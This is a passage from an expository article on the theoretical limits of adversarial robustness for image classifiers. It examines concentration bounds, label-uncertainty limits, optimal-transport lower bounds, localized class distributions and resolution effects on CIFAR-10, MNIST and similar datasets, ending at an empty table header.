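The terms on the right are the modelling error (from the restricted collection), the sampling error, and the optimization error (from the imperfect search). A richer collection reduces the modelling error but usually increases the other two. Half-spaces are a simple collection with few parameters to fit, and the distance formula lets the search evaluate each candidate exactly.

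Nobody can compute the three parts separately for real images, because h is unknown. But h is never below α, so their total must be small when the estimate is close to α. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, h(0.05, ε) must lie between 5% and about 6.28%, so the modelling and optimization errors, which cannot be negative, add up to at most about 1.3 points. For MNIST at 0.3, the limit is about 0.75 points. Even a perfect search through sets of every shape could not lower the estimates by more than this. The sampling error of the final counts is smaller, at about 0.14 points for CIFAR-10 with 30,000 test images.

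The box estimate of 18.13% left a 13-point range in which h could lie, so it mattered a great deal whether boxes were a good choice. That question hardly matters for half-spaces with these datasets and budgets. This supports Prescott and colleagues' conclusion that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these benchmarks, if concentration means h, which does not depend on labels.

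### Why images escape the theorems

Under ℓ2 distance, the explanation is that images vary far more in a few directions than in the rest. Gilmer and colleagues found that MNIST is highly stretched along a few principal components, unlike a sphere, which has the same variance in every direction.

More recent work has found the same pattern elsewhere. According to *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026), the variance of CIFAR-10 images along the jth principal component falls roughly as j to the power −1.35 between the 11th component and the 200th, so the 200th has about a fiftieth of the variance of the 11th. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes a similar shape in a range of image datasets, with around ten large variances followed by a power-law decline, unlike uncorrelated Gaussian data. One reason is that some factors affect a whole picture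 at once. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, give illumination and pose as examples.

If the values in CIFAR-10 images were independent, σ₁ would be only 0.25, and the ℓ2 formula would give h(0.05, 0.5) = 64%. For the real images, the half-space along the top principal component grew from 5.27% to 5.93% at ε = 0.49. If the data are roughly Gaussian in that direction, this growth implies a standard deviation of about 8. A perturbation of size 0.5 is then only a sixteenth of a standard deviation, and the formula gives 5.7%.

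Gilmer and colleagues had guessed that a theorem like theirs might hold for a Gaussian with unequal variances, if the variances were large in enough directions. The formula makes this guess precise. An error region grows substantially once ε is comparable with σ₁, while the typical distance between two points depends on the sum of the variances in all directions. An attack of that size is small compared with the distances between images only if the sum is many times σ₁². For a spherical Gaussian in d dimensions, the sum is d times σ₁². For CIFAR-10, the sum is about 192 and σ₁² is about 70, so the ratio is roughly 3. Gaussian data with those variances would be about as concentrated as a spherical Gaussian in three dimensions, even though each image has 3,072 values.

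This explanation doesn't carry over to ℓ∞ attacks, the only kind that Prescott and colleagues tested. For Gaussian data, concentration under ℓ∞ distance depends on how much the most variable pixel varies. If that pixel has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the budget is 8/255, the ℓ∞ formula gives h = 6.4% for α = 5%, very close to the 6.28% measured on CIFAR-10. The formula would give the same 6.4% if all the pixels were independent, so we can learn little about the structure of photographs from the low ℓ∞ figures. They are low mainly because the budget is small compared with the range of a single pixel. On MNIST the effect is probably stronger because most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A half-space that depends on a few pixels takes in few more digit images when its boundary moves by 0.3, since few pixels have values in between.

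Under ℓ2 distance, the structure of images helps a classifier only if its errors lie in the direction of greatest variance. For CIFAR-10, that direction is probably close to overall brightness. A classifier that made full use of it would mislabel the brightest 5% of photographs, or the darkest 5%, regardless of what they showed, and label all the others correctly.

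## Limits that take the labels into account

Zhang and Evans object that limits based on the concentration function h allow for classifiers that no sensible training method would produce. An example is a classifier that is wrong about only the brightest 5% of photographs. Randomly reassigning the CIFAR-10 labels would leave h unchanged, although nobody could then train a classifier that worked on new images. The best robustness that a trainable classifier can achieve may therefore be well below 1 − h.

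### An error region in the wrong place

Zhang and Evans illustrate the problem with two round Gaussian clusters of equal size. They prove that under ℓ2 distance, the error region that expands least is a half-space on the outer side of one cluster. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 1, the centres are 4 apart, and the plane halfway between them separates the classes, the half-space for a 5% error rate starts 1.28 beyond that cluster's centre and 3.28 from the plane.

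The proof applies the Gaussian inequality to each cluster separately. An overall error rate of 5% could mean 5% of each cluster, or 10% of one cluster and none of the other. With ε = 1, errors covering 5% of each cluster expand to at least 26% of all points. Errors covering 10% of one cluster can expand to as little as 39% of that cluster, or 19.5% of all points. The expanded set is therefore smallest when nearly all the errors are in one cluster, and the outer half-space puts as many of them there as possible.

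The points in that half-space are the easiest to classify. All their neighbours have the same label, so even a simple rule such as copying the label of the nearest training point would get them right. A trained classifier is more likely to err near the border between the labels. If it places that border 0.74 too far to one side, its error rate is also 5%, but an attacker with ε = 1 can raise it to 28%. For a classifier like this, the concentration limit of 80.5% robustness is about 8 points too high.

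### Label uncertainty

To exclude implausible error regions, Zhang and Evans needed a property that the errors of real classifiers share. They chose label uncertainty, which measures how far human annotators disagree with the label a dataset assigns to an image:

label uncertainty = 1 − (share of annotators who chose the assigned label) + (share who chose the most popular other label).

An image labeled "cat" in the dataset has a label uncertainty of 0.5 if 70% of annotators call it a cat and 20% call it a dog. The score is 0 when every annotator chooses the assigned label, 1 when another label is just as popular, and 2 when every annotator chooses the same different label. The label uncertainty of a region is the average over the images in it.

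The annotations come from CIFAR-10H, a dataset for which Peterson and colleagues collected labels from several people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. (Zhang and Evans also write that some 400 images score above 1.2, which can't be right if only about 200 score above 0.7.)

They then trained networks of several designs, with and without adversarial training, and checked their errors at regular intervals. As a network became more accurate, the average label uncertainty of its remaining errors rose. For the robust networks on RobustBench, the average was between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all test images.

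So errors are more common on ambiguous images, but most occur on images that are not ambiguous. An image scores below 1 whenever its assigned label is the annotators' most common choice. If the average score is at most 0.23, no more than 23% of the errors can score 1 or higher, so at least three-quarters of these networks' errors are on images whose assigned label is the annotators' most common choice.

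### Searching among uncertain images

The new limit adds a condition to the old minimisation, which now looks for the set with the smallest ε-expansion, measured by probability, among all sets with probability at least α and label uncertainty at least γ. One minus the probability of that expansion is the intrinsic robustness of classifiers whose errors meet the same two conditions. The proof is the same as for h, and setting γ to 0 gives the limit without labels. Zhang and Evans set γ to 0.17, the bottom of the range they had found on RobustBench.

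Their search places balls one at a time for ℓ2 attacks, as Mahloujifar and colleagues' search did, and places cubes the same way for ℓ∞ attacks. The main new step is to discard any ball or cube whose images have an average label uncertainty below γ.

The human labels exist only for the test images, so the search was run on 5,000 of these images and the result was measured on the other 5,000.

For ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255 and classifiers with 8% error, the search gave a limit on robust accuracy of about 82%, compared with about 90% without labels. The best network on RobustBench at that time, with roughly the same error rate, had a robust accuracy of 66%. On these figures, ordinary errors account for 8 of the 34 points it lost, concentration for 2 and uncertain labels for 8, which leaves 16 unexplained. Zhang and Evans conclude that inputs with uncertain labels may be a more fundamental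 cause of vulnerability than concentration.

### Whether 82% is a ceiling

As with h, finding one region that expands to about 18% shows that the limit on robustness at that error rate is at least 82%. They describe 82% as the most one can hope for, but a region that expands less might exist, which would raise the limit. The true limit for this family of classifiers could be anywhere from 82% up to the 92% that the error rate alone allows.

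Zhang and Evans also argue that their limit is more accurate because it is closer to what trained networks achieve. But a poor search would also bring the limit closer, as the earlier box search did.

In their results for α = 5%, the limit depends heavily on the shapes. Both columns give limits measured on the held-out images and averaged over five runs, using the same kind of search.

| Budget | Limit without labels | Limit with labels |
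| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| ℓ2, 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

At 8/255, using labels lowers the limit by 1.4 points. Switching from half-spaces, which give 93.7% without labels, to cubes lowers it by about as much. At 16/255, the choice of shape matters slightly more than the labels do. The headline comparison, at 8% error, is between 90% for half-spaces without labels and 82% for cubes with labels, so part of the difference may come from the shapes. The limit with labels also drops from 91% to 82% as the error rate rises from 5% to 8%. It is unclear whether uncertain regions that expand slowly become scarce that quickly or the search gets worse at finding them. The effect of labels is clearer for large ℓ2 budgets, where it reaches 9 points.

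A convergence theorem holds for this search, as it did for boxes, but imperfect human labels weaken it. If the annotators' shares differ from the true ones by δ on average, summed over all ten classes, the estimate converges only to a value between the limits for γ − δ/α and γ + δ/α. With α = 5%, an average difference of 0.01 shifts the threshold by 0.2, which is more than the threshold itself (0.17).

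The condition on labels also only approximates what training methods can produce. A classifier could satisfy it and still be wrong only inside a few dozen oddly placed cubes. Some of the "errors" are mistakes in the dataset. If an image is mislabelled, classifying it correctly enlarges the classifier's error region.

### Letting the classifier abstain

If ambiguous images cause much of the vulnerability, a classifier should do much better when allowed to skip them. Zhang and Evans tested this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues, with perturbations of up to 8/255. They left out the 2% of test images with label uncertainty above 0.7. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, and robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%.

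Leaving out these images could have raised robust accuracy to at most 60.7%, if the network had failed under attack on every one of them. The small rise implies that it failed on roughly 85% of them, compared with about 40% of all images. Without an attack, it misclassified about 40% of the omitted images, compared with 10% of all images. Very ambiguous images are thus much more vulnerable than others, but they are so few that they account for less than 2 of the 40 percentage points by which the network falls short of perfect robustness. Zhang and Evans call abstention a promising path, but this result suggests that it can't raise robust accuracy much on CIFAR-10 unless the classifier skips many more images.

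A deployed classifier would also have to recognise ambiguous images without asking a panel of people. Zhang and Evans tried to replace the human labels with confident learning, a method that uses a network's predicted probabilities to find likely mistakes in a dataset's labels. More than 30% of the images it selected had a human label uncertainty of 0. Fewer than a quarter had an uncertainty above 0.5, regardless of how many images the method selected. The constrained limit is therefore hard to compute for datasets without annotations like CIFAR-10H's.

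### Images that an attacker can make identical

Labels can also limit robustness without any assumption about the classifier's errors. If a cat picture and a dog picture are at most 2ε apart, an attacker who can change an image by up to ε can turn either into the picture halfway between them. The classifier has to give that picture one label, so it cannot be right about both originals under attack. This argument uses the corrupted-instance definition, in which the classifier must recover the original image's label.

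*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) turned this into an exact formula for two classes. For example, suppose three cats lie on a line at 3, 8 and 12, and three dogs at 2, 4 and 9. With ε = 1, a cat and a dog conflict if they are at most 2 apart, so the cat at 3 conflicts with the dogs at 2 and 4, and the cat at 8 conflicts with the dog at 9. If each animal can be used only once, at most two conflicting pairs can be formed, because the cat at 3 can be in only one. Any classifier must fail on at least one animal in each pair, so its error under attack is at least 2 out of 6, or 33%.

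A classifier that labels points below 6 "dog" and points above 6 "cat" achieves this. It misclassifies only the cat at 3 and the dog at 9, and a move of 1 cannot push any of the other four across the border. For finite samples, a classical theorem about pairings guarantees that some classifier reaches the bound. If ε is below 0.5, no cat conflicts with a dog and the lowest possible error is zero.

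For two equally common classes with any distributions, the formula is

lowest error under attack = ½ · (1 − C).

C is the smallest possible fraction of pairs more than 2ε apart when points drawn at random from one class are paired with points drawn at random from the other. Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies how to find the best such pairing. In the example, at least one of the three pairs has to be more than 2ε apart, so C is 1/3 and the lowest error is again 33%. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses optimal transport to derive limits of this kind, including some based on the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

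Bhagoji and his co-authors also solved the case of two Gaussian clusters. For the clusters from before, with centres 4 apart but each point now labelled by the cluster it came from, the lowest error under an ℓ2 attack is Φ(ε − 2). This is 2.3% without an attacker, 16% at ε = 1 and 50% at ε = 2. A flat border halfway between the clusters is optimal for every ε. For ℓ∞ attacks, the best border can depend on ε, because an attacker can erase the difference between the centres in any coordinate where it is less than 2ε. A classifier that relies on many such small differences may be the most accurate on unaltered points, but an attack can remove the differences it relies on.

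Bhagoji and colleagues point out that this kind of limit has two advantages over concentration. It can be informative even if some classifier makes no errors on unaltered images, and it does not require the budget to exceed a threshold. However, a limit of zero error does not indicate how vulnerable a classifier will be once it makes mistakes.

### Two classes of real images

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the formula to 2,000 training images from each of two classes per dataset. They used the digits 3 and 7 from MNIST, and cats and horses, which are classes 3 and 7, from CIFAR-10. They computed the distance between every image in one class and every image in the other, marked the pairs at most 2ε apart, and found the largest set of these pairs in which no image appears more than once. They compared the result with the error of adversarially trained networks on the same images.

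Under ℓ2 attacks, the networks did worse than the best possible classifier, and the gap widened as the attack budget grew. Training failed to converge above a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. It failed earliest on CIFAR-10 even though the two classes there are the furthest apart, as shown by the much larger budget needed to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing.

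For ℓ∞ attacks on the CIFAR-10 pair, the lowest possible error stays at zero until ε is about 0.2, more than six times the usual budget of 8/255. On MNIST it stays at zero until ε is nearly 0.5. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the classifier can only guess.

### More than two classes

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the calculation to any number of classes. With three or more classes, an attacker may turn three or more images of different classes into the same picture, so considering pairs is not enough. The method records every such group in a "conflict hypergraph", a network whose links can join more than two points. For each image v, let q(v) be the probability that the classifier gets it right whatever the attacker does. A linear program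 finds the lowest possible error by maximizing the average of q(v), subject to the condition that the values in each conflicting group add up to no more than 1.

Suppose a dataset has three equally likely images of different classes, each at distance s from the other two. Once ε reaches 0.5s, every pair conflicts. The best classifier then chooses at random between the two classes wherever two neighbourhoods overlap, so every q(v) is one half and the error is 50%. At ε = 0.577s, all three neighbourhoods meet at a single point. The three probabilities can then sum to at most 1, so the lowest possible error rises to 67%.

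On real images, these larger groups hardly matter until the budget is very large. In the full CIFAR-10 training set, with an ℓ2 budget of 3, there are about 3 million conflicting groups of three and 10 million of four, but adding them to the program did not change the result. They also make the computation much slower. At a budget of 4, it took about three minutes with pairs alone, nearly three hours with groups of three and more than a day with groups of four.

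Trained networks again had errors far above the lowest possible. Dai and colleagues trained networks on three-class problems with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output. On aeroplanes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, the error under attack did not fall much below 60% at a budget for which the lowest possible error is close to zero. Random guessing would give 67%. The comparison uses the training images, so the networks had not fitted even their own training data. When they left the conflicting images out of training on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 3, the error rose from 57% to 64%, which suggests that those images were not the cause of the high error.

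Certified networks can give a mathematical guarantee that no attack within the budget will succeed on a given image. The best ones had an error of 60% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 1 and 80% at a budget of 2, while the optimum is zero at both. These figures overstate the gap somewhat, because every image without a guarantee counts as an error, even if no attack on it would succeed.

### Measured distances between classes

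The limits are so low because images of different classes are far apart in pixel space. According to Dai and colleagues, the average ℓ2 distance from a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of another class ranges from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks. At the usual budget of 0.5, two images conflict only if they are at most 1 apart. For MNIST, the averages range from 4.3 for the digit 1 to 7.1 for the digit 0. In MNIST, 4 and 7 each conflict most with 9. In CIFAR-10, birds conflict most with deer, and both conflict a good deal with frogs. Cats and dogs are not among the worst pairs, so classes that look alike to a person are not necessarily close in pixel space.

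In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes instead of the averages. Restricted ImageNet contains ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, here at 64 by 64 pixels. The last column gives half the smallest distance between training images of different classes, which is the perturbation budget at which the first conflict appears.

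| Dataset | ε in their tests | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | First conflict at ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

They first removed a few bad examples. SVHN had one picture that appeared twice with different labels and another that was very noisy. Restricted ImageNet had three pictures that appeared both as a cat and as a dog, and two noisy ones.

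A large ℓ∞ distance is less impressive than it may seem, because it is the largest difference among all the pixel values, and a single value is enough to keep two images apart. The closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes differ by 54 of the 255 steps in at least one value, but a difference that large is unsurprising between unrelated photographs. In *It Is All About Data*, a survey of how data affect robustness, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) note that there is no standard way to measure separation on concrete datasets. An average ℓ2 distance, a smallest ℓ∞ distance and a count of conflicting pairs can rank the same datasets differently.

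If every two points of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. Yang and colleagues prove this by giving each input the label of the nearest class. After a change smaller than r, a point is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. The paper concludes that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on datasets with this separation. Tsipras and colleagues had constructed data on which every accurate classifier must be vulnerable, but their proof requires allowing changes at least as large as the distance between the two classes' averages in each feature. In CIFAR-10, even the closest images of different classes are nearly seven times as far apart as the largest change usually allowed.

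Yang and colleagues also checked that ordinary networks can represent such a classifier. They trained networks on both the training and test images and reached a robust accuracy of 99.99% on CIFAR-10, 99.98% on MNIST and 99.90% on SVHN. When they trained only on the training images, their best CIFAR-10 network before other improvements had a robust accuracy of 91% on those images but only 49% on the test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize well.

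### Why a finite sample can mislead

Yang and colleagues' construction uses the distance to a whole class, meaning every image that could belong to it. Choosing the nearest class can fail when only a sample of each class is available. A new photograph of a cat may be at least 0.22 from every dog in the training set and still be closer to one of those dogs than to any cat in the set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about distributions while their measurements are about datasets, and that images of different classes may come closer together as the sample grows.

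Calculations by Dai and colleagues show this happening. For the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7, they computed the lowest possible error from 1,000 training images per class and from all the training images, about 6,000 per class.

| ε (ℓ2) | 1,000 images per class | All training images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 2.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| 3.5 | 22.8% | 25.9% |

The lowest error on a sample rises on average as the sample grows, because the best classifier for a sample can adapt to those particular images. The best classifier for the whole distribution has, on average, the same error on a random sample as on the distribution, and the best classifier for the sample does at least as well there. The lowest error on a sample therefore underestimates, on average, the lowest error possible on the distribution. Apart from chance variation, it is still a valid lower bound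 on the error of any classifier, but a result of zero does not mean that zero error is achievable on new images.

The conflict calculation can give a lowest error far below the true one. In an extreme example, a sample has 50,000 points with 3,072 independent Gaussian coordinates of standard deviation 0.25, about the spread of CIFAR-10 pixel values, and a coin toss decides each point's label. No classifier can do better than 50% error on new points, even without an attacker. But the closest two points in the sample are about 18 apart in ℓ2 distance, so the calculation would give a lowest error of zero for any budget below 9. Such data are also highly concentrated, and neither the concentration nor the unavoidable error would be detectable from distances within a sample.

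Photographs are not labelled at random, and people rarely change their minds about what a picture shows after a small alteration. This is better evidence that the classes are mostly separate than the distances between sample images, which support a narrower conclusion. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images was within 0.22 of a training image of another class, so it is unlikely that more than about 3 in 10,000 new photographs would be that close to one of the 50,000 training images with a different label. How many would be that close to other possible photographs of a different class depends on how far each class extends beyond the sampled images.

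## The volume images occupy and the effect of resolution

The cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees adversarial examples only while U, the upper bound on a class's probability density, is below 2πε · exp(πε²). This threshold depends on resolution through ε. If an attacker may change each value in an image by a fixed amount on average, ε² grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d, so the threshold grows exponentially with d. If U stayed fixed, nearly every image would become vulnerable at a high enough resolution, but if U also grows exponentially, the guarantee may never apply. Nobody can measure a density in thousands of dimensions, but a volume is easier to estimate, and a class that lies entirely within a volume V has a U of at least 1/V.

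### Localized classes

A distribution is localized if nearly all its probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with dimension. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, call such distributions "concentrated", but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localized" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure. The uniform distribution over a cube has strong concentration of measure but is not localized. A class spread uniformly over a slightly smaller cube has both properties.

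The first theorem of Pal and colleagues concerns data in a ball of radius 1 and an ℓ2 attacker with budget ε. If some classifier fails under attack on at most a share δ of inputs, at least one class must be localized:

1. The classifier's failure rate is an average over the classes, so for at least one class it is no more than δ. Let A be the region that the classifier assigns to that class, and let A′ be the part of A at least ε away from everything outside A.
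2. An image of the class withstands every attack only if it lies in A′, so A′ holds at least 1 − δ of the class's probability.
3. Expanding A′ by ε gives a set that still fits inside A. Write r(X) for the dth root of the volume of X, and B for the whole ball. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which gives the least volume that such an expansion can have, implies that r(A) ≥ r(A′) + ε · r(B).
4. A is no larger than B, so the volume of A′ is at most (1 − ε)ᵈ times that of A, which is less than exp(−εd) times.

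In 3,072 dimensions with ε = 0.01, A′ takes up at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of A.

This result is weaker than it looks, because Pal and colleagues also assume that no change of size ε can take an image out of the ball. All the data must then lie in a smaller ball of radius 1 − ε, which has (1 − ε)ᵈ times the volume of the full ball, so every class is localized before anyone trains a classifier. Robustness adds only that the volume each class occupies is small compared with the class's own region instead of the whole ball.

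The cube theorem gives a necessary condition without this assumption. Its proof shows that the safe images of a class that receives at most half the cube occupy at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube's volume. A classifier can be robust on 90% of the class only if 90% of the class fits into a volume that small. This bound is 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the cube at ε = 3, but about 15% at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, where the condition is hardly restrictive.

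### Separation between the classes

Localization does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be mostly separated. Each class k has a set Sₖ that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share η of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Some classifier then fails under attack on at most δ + η of inputs. It gives the label k to every point within ε of Sₖ and more than ε from all the other sets. An image in Sₖ that is more than 2ε from the other sets keeps its label after a change of size ε, because it is still within ε of Sₖ and more than ε from the others.

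This proof depends on the separation between the sets, not their volumes. Yang and colleagues also relied on separation when they gave each input the label of the nearest class, and the new theorem extends their argument to classes that overlap slightly. Pal and colleagues give an example that shows how little volume can matter. In a cube with coordinates from −1 to 1, one class is spread evenly over the points whose first coordinate is within 0.025 of zero, and the other over the points whose second coordinate is within 0.025 of zero. Each class fills 2.5% of the cube in any number of dimensions. Yet there is a classifier that an ℓ2 attacker with ε = 0.02 can defeat on at most 6.5% of inputs.

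Pal and colleagues suggest that a better construction might need a gap of only ε instead of 2ε. This cannot work in general, because if the gap is less than 2ε, an attacker can still turn an image from each class into the same picture.

They also show how localized data can fall outside the guarantee of the sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. One class lies within an angle of 0.1 of a fixed point on the sphere, with every angle from 0 to 0.1 equally likely. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The small class's density is unbounded near its centre, so the theorem gives no guarantee. If a flat cut separates the classes, an attacker who can move points by at most 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of the small class across it, and almost none of the large class, because in high dimensions nearly all of the large class lies near the equator, far from the cut.

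Pal and colleagues argue that photographs meet the separation condition, because a small change to a picture of a dog does not make a person mistake it for a cat. They add that the sets of dog and cat pictures may be so complicated that finding a robust classifier is computationally hard.

### A classifier for data near flat surfaces

For one kind of localized data, Pal and colleagues constructed the robust classifier explicitly. They assume that each class lies close to its own linear subspace, meaning a flat surface of low dimension through the origin. The classifier tries to write an input x as a weighted sum of a few training images s₁, s₂, … plus a small remainder e. It minimises

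Σ|cᵢ| + (κ/2) · ‖e‖², subject to x = Σcᵢsᵢ + e,

where the cᵢ are the weights, ‖e‖ is the ℓ2 length of e and κ is the penalty on the remainder. Penalising the absolute values sets most of the weights to zero.

An equivalent problem is to find the point v closest to κx in the many-sided solid defined by the conditions |sᵢ · v| ≤ 1, one for each training image. If κx is outside the solid, v lies on one of its faces. Each face corresponds to a few training images, and the classifier outputs the most common label among them. All inputs whose closest points lie on the same face get the same label, so an attacker cannot change the label without moving the closest point to another face. These inputs form a region that extends without limit in some directions, so some very large changes leave the label unchanged.

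They tested this on MNIST digits scaled to length 1, with 10,000 training images, and got about 97% of unaltered digits right. They compared their classifier with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority answer. When they restricted attacks to the regions where their own classifier has a guarantee, the smoothed network's accuracy fell below chance at a budget of about 0.4. This comparison favours their classifier because it cannot fail inside those regions, and an attack without the restriction did fool their classifier. For CIFAR-10, they first had to convert the pictures into features computed by a neural network. A small change to the pixels might alter those features a great deal, a problem they leave for later work.

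### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues isolated the effect of resolution by enlarging MNIST. They replaced each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels, so that b = 2 gives images of 56 by 56. They then proved that the best possible robustness is the same at both sizes once the budget is rescaled. If every classifier for the original digits is vulnerable at ε on at least a share p of a class, then every classifier for the enlarged digits is vulnerable at bε on at least the same share, and the reverse also holds. The proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other:

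- To classify an original digit, enlarge it and use any classifier for enlarged digits. A change of ℓ2 length ε becomes a change of length bε.
- To classify an enlarged digit, average each block and use any classifier for original digits. A change of length bε shrinks to at most ε.

The mean squared change per pixel, ε²/d, is the same in both cases.

The enlarged digits occupy zero volume because all the pixels in a block must be equal. This makes U infinite, so the cube theorem does not guarantee adversarial examples for them at any perturbation budget. Volume can therefore fall to zero without making a robust classifier easier or harder to build.

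In the experiments, ordinary networks became much more vulnerable as the digit images grew. For adversarially trained networks, the ℓ2 change needed to fool them doubled when the images went from 28 by 28 to 56 by 56 pixels, and doubled again at 112 by 112, as the theorem implies for the best possible classifiers. Their accuracy also dropped abruptly once ε passed a threshold. Shafahi and colleagues suspected from these results that the adversarially trained networks were close to the fundamental limit. But the doubling is weak evidence, because even a poor classifier would show it if it averaged the blocks first. Later measurements also make it unlikely that the networks were close to the limit, since Mahloujifar and colleagues found an MNIST error region that grows far less under ℓ2 attacks than the error region of a network designed for robustness.

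Shafahi and colleagues also compared the digits at 56 by 56 with CIFAR-10. The two problems have almost the same number of dimensions (3,136 and 3,072) and ten classes each, but networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training, so the number of dimensions cannot explain the difference. They attribute at least part of it to a stricter limit for CIFAR-10, arguing that photographs vary in more ways and so have a lower U. But the networks may also have been worse on CIFAR-10, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Doubling the average distances that Dai and colleagues measured between digits of different classes gives 8.6 to 14.2, compared with 8.2 to 10.9 for CIFAR-10, so the photographs are not much closer to other classes than the digits are.

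### Estimating the volume of a class

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization at several resolutions of the same pictures, shrinking large originals instead of enlarging small ones. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures made by ten AI image generators, and the task is to identify the generator.

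For each class, they computed the principal components of its images and drew a box, aligned with those directions, just large enough to hold them all. The volume of the box is the product of its side lengths, and the localization rate is

λ = −ln(volume)/d.

The typical side of the box (the geometric mean) then has length exp(−λ).

Such a box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions. A VegSeed class has 300 images, while a 96 by 96 pixel colour image has 27,648 dimensions. The researchers therefore flipped, rotated, cropped, filtered and compressed the images to make 100 versions of each VegSeed image, 60 of each Food-30 image and 36 of each ResynthDB image. This gave them at least 30,000 images per class. For whole datasets, they used random subsets of 35,000 images.

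| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all classes together | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, all classes together | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes together | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

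With λ = 0.80 in 3,072 dimensions, a class fits into a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷, and U is at least exp(0.80 × 3,072). The cube theorem then guarantees nothing until πε² reaches about 2,458, which means an ε of about 28, or half the diagonal of the cube. Robust classification is impossible at that ε regardless of the theorem, because an attacker allowed changes that large can turn every image into the same uniform grey. In general, the guarantee starts when ε is about √(λ/π) times the diagonal. For VegSeed at 96 by 96, the guarantee starts at an ε of 160, and the diagonal is 166. If λ exceeded π, the theorem would guarantee nothing for any possible attack.

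### Augmented copies and loose boxes

These estimates use few real photographs. The 100 versions of one picture are more alike than 100 new photographs would be, so a box around them may leave out much of the true class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the versions as a numerical device, not an attempt to sample the real distribution.

At 96 by 96 there are barely more images than dimensions, and a sample of that size has almost no spread in some directions by chance. For 30,000 independent Gaussian images, this effect would add about 0.4 to λ at 96 by 96 but only 0.03 at 32 by 32, whatever the true spread. Some of the rise in λ from 0.80 to 2.91 is therefore an artefact, which may be larger here because the copies are not independent.

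The boxes cause an error in the other direction. Each one has to reach the most extreme image along every component, so most of it is empty. By this method, 30,000 points spread evenly over the whole 32-by-32 cube would have a λ of about −0.8, when the correct value is 0. Neither error changes the conclusion about the cube theorem. At ε = 0.5, a λ of 0.0006 is enough to remove the guarantee, and the estimates are more than a thousand times higher.

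They are much weaker evidence that robust classifiers exist. Most of the localization is common to all the classes in a dataset, as the whole-dataset rows show. It probably arises because images are smooth, with neighbouring pixels becoming more alike as resolution rises. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that robustness also requires the classes to be separated, which they consider generally intractable to check for real image distributions.

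### Attacks at four resolutions

The theory could not settle the matter, so the researchers attacked 192 networks covering four designs, three datasets and four image sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They tested each design undefended and with one of three defenses: adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, or a denoising step. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

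The table shows the most robust of the 16 networks for each dataset and size. The ℓ2 distance is √(d × mean squared change), where d is three times the number of pixels.

| Dataset | Measure | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
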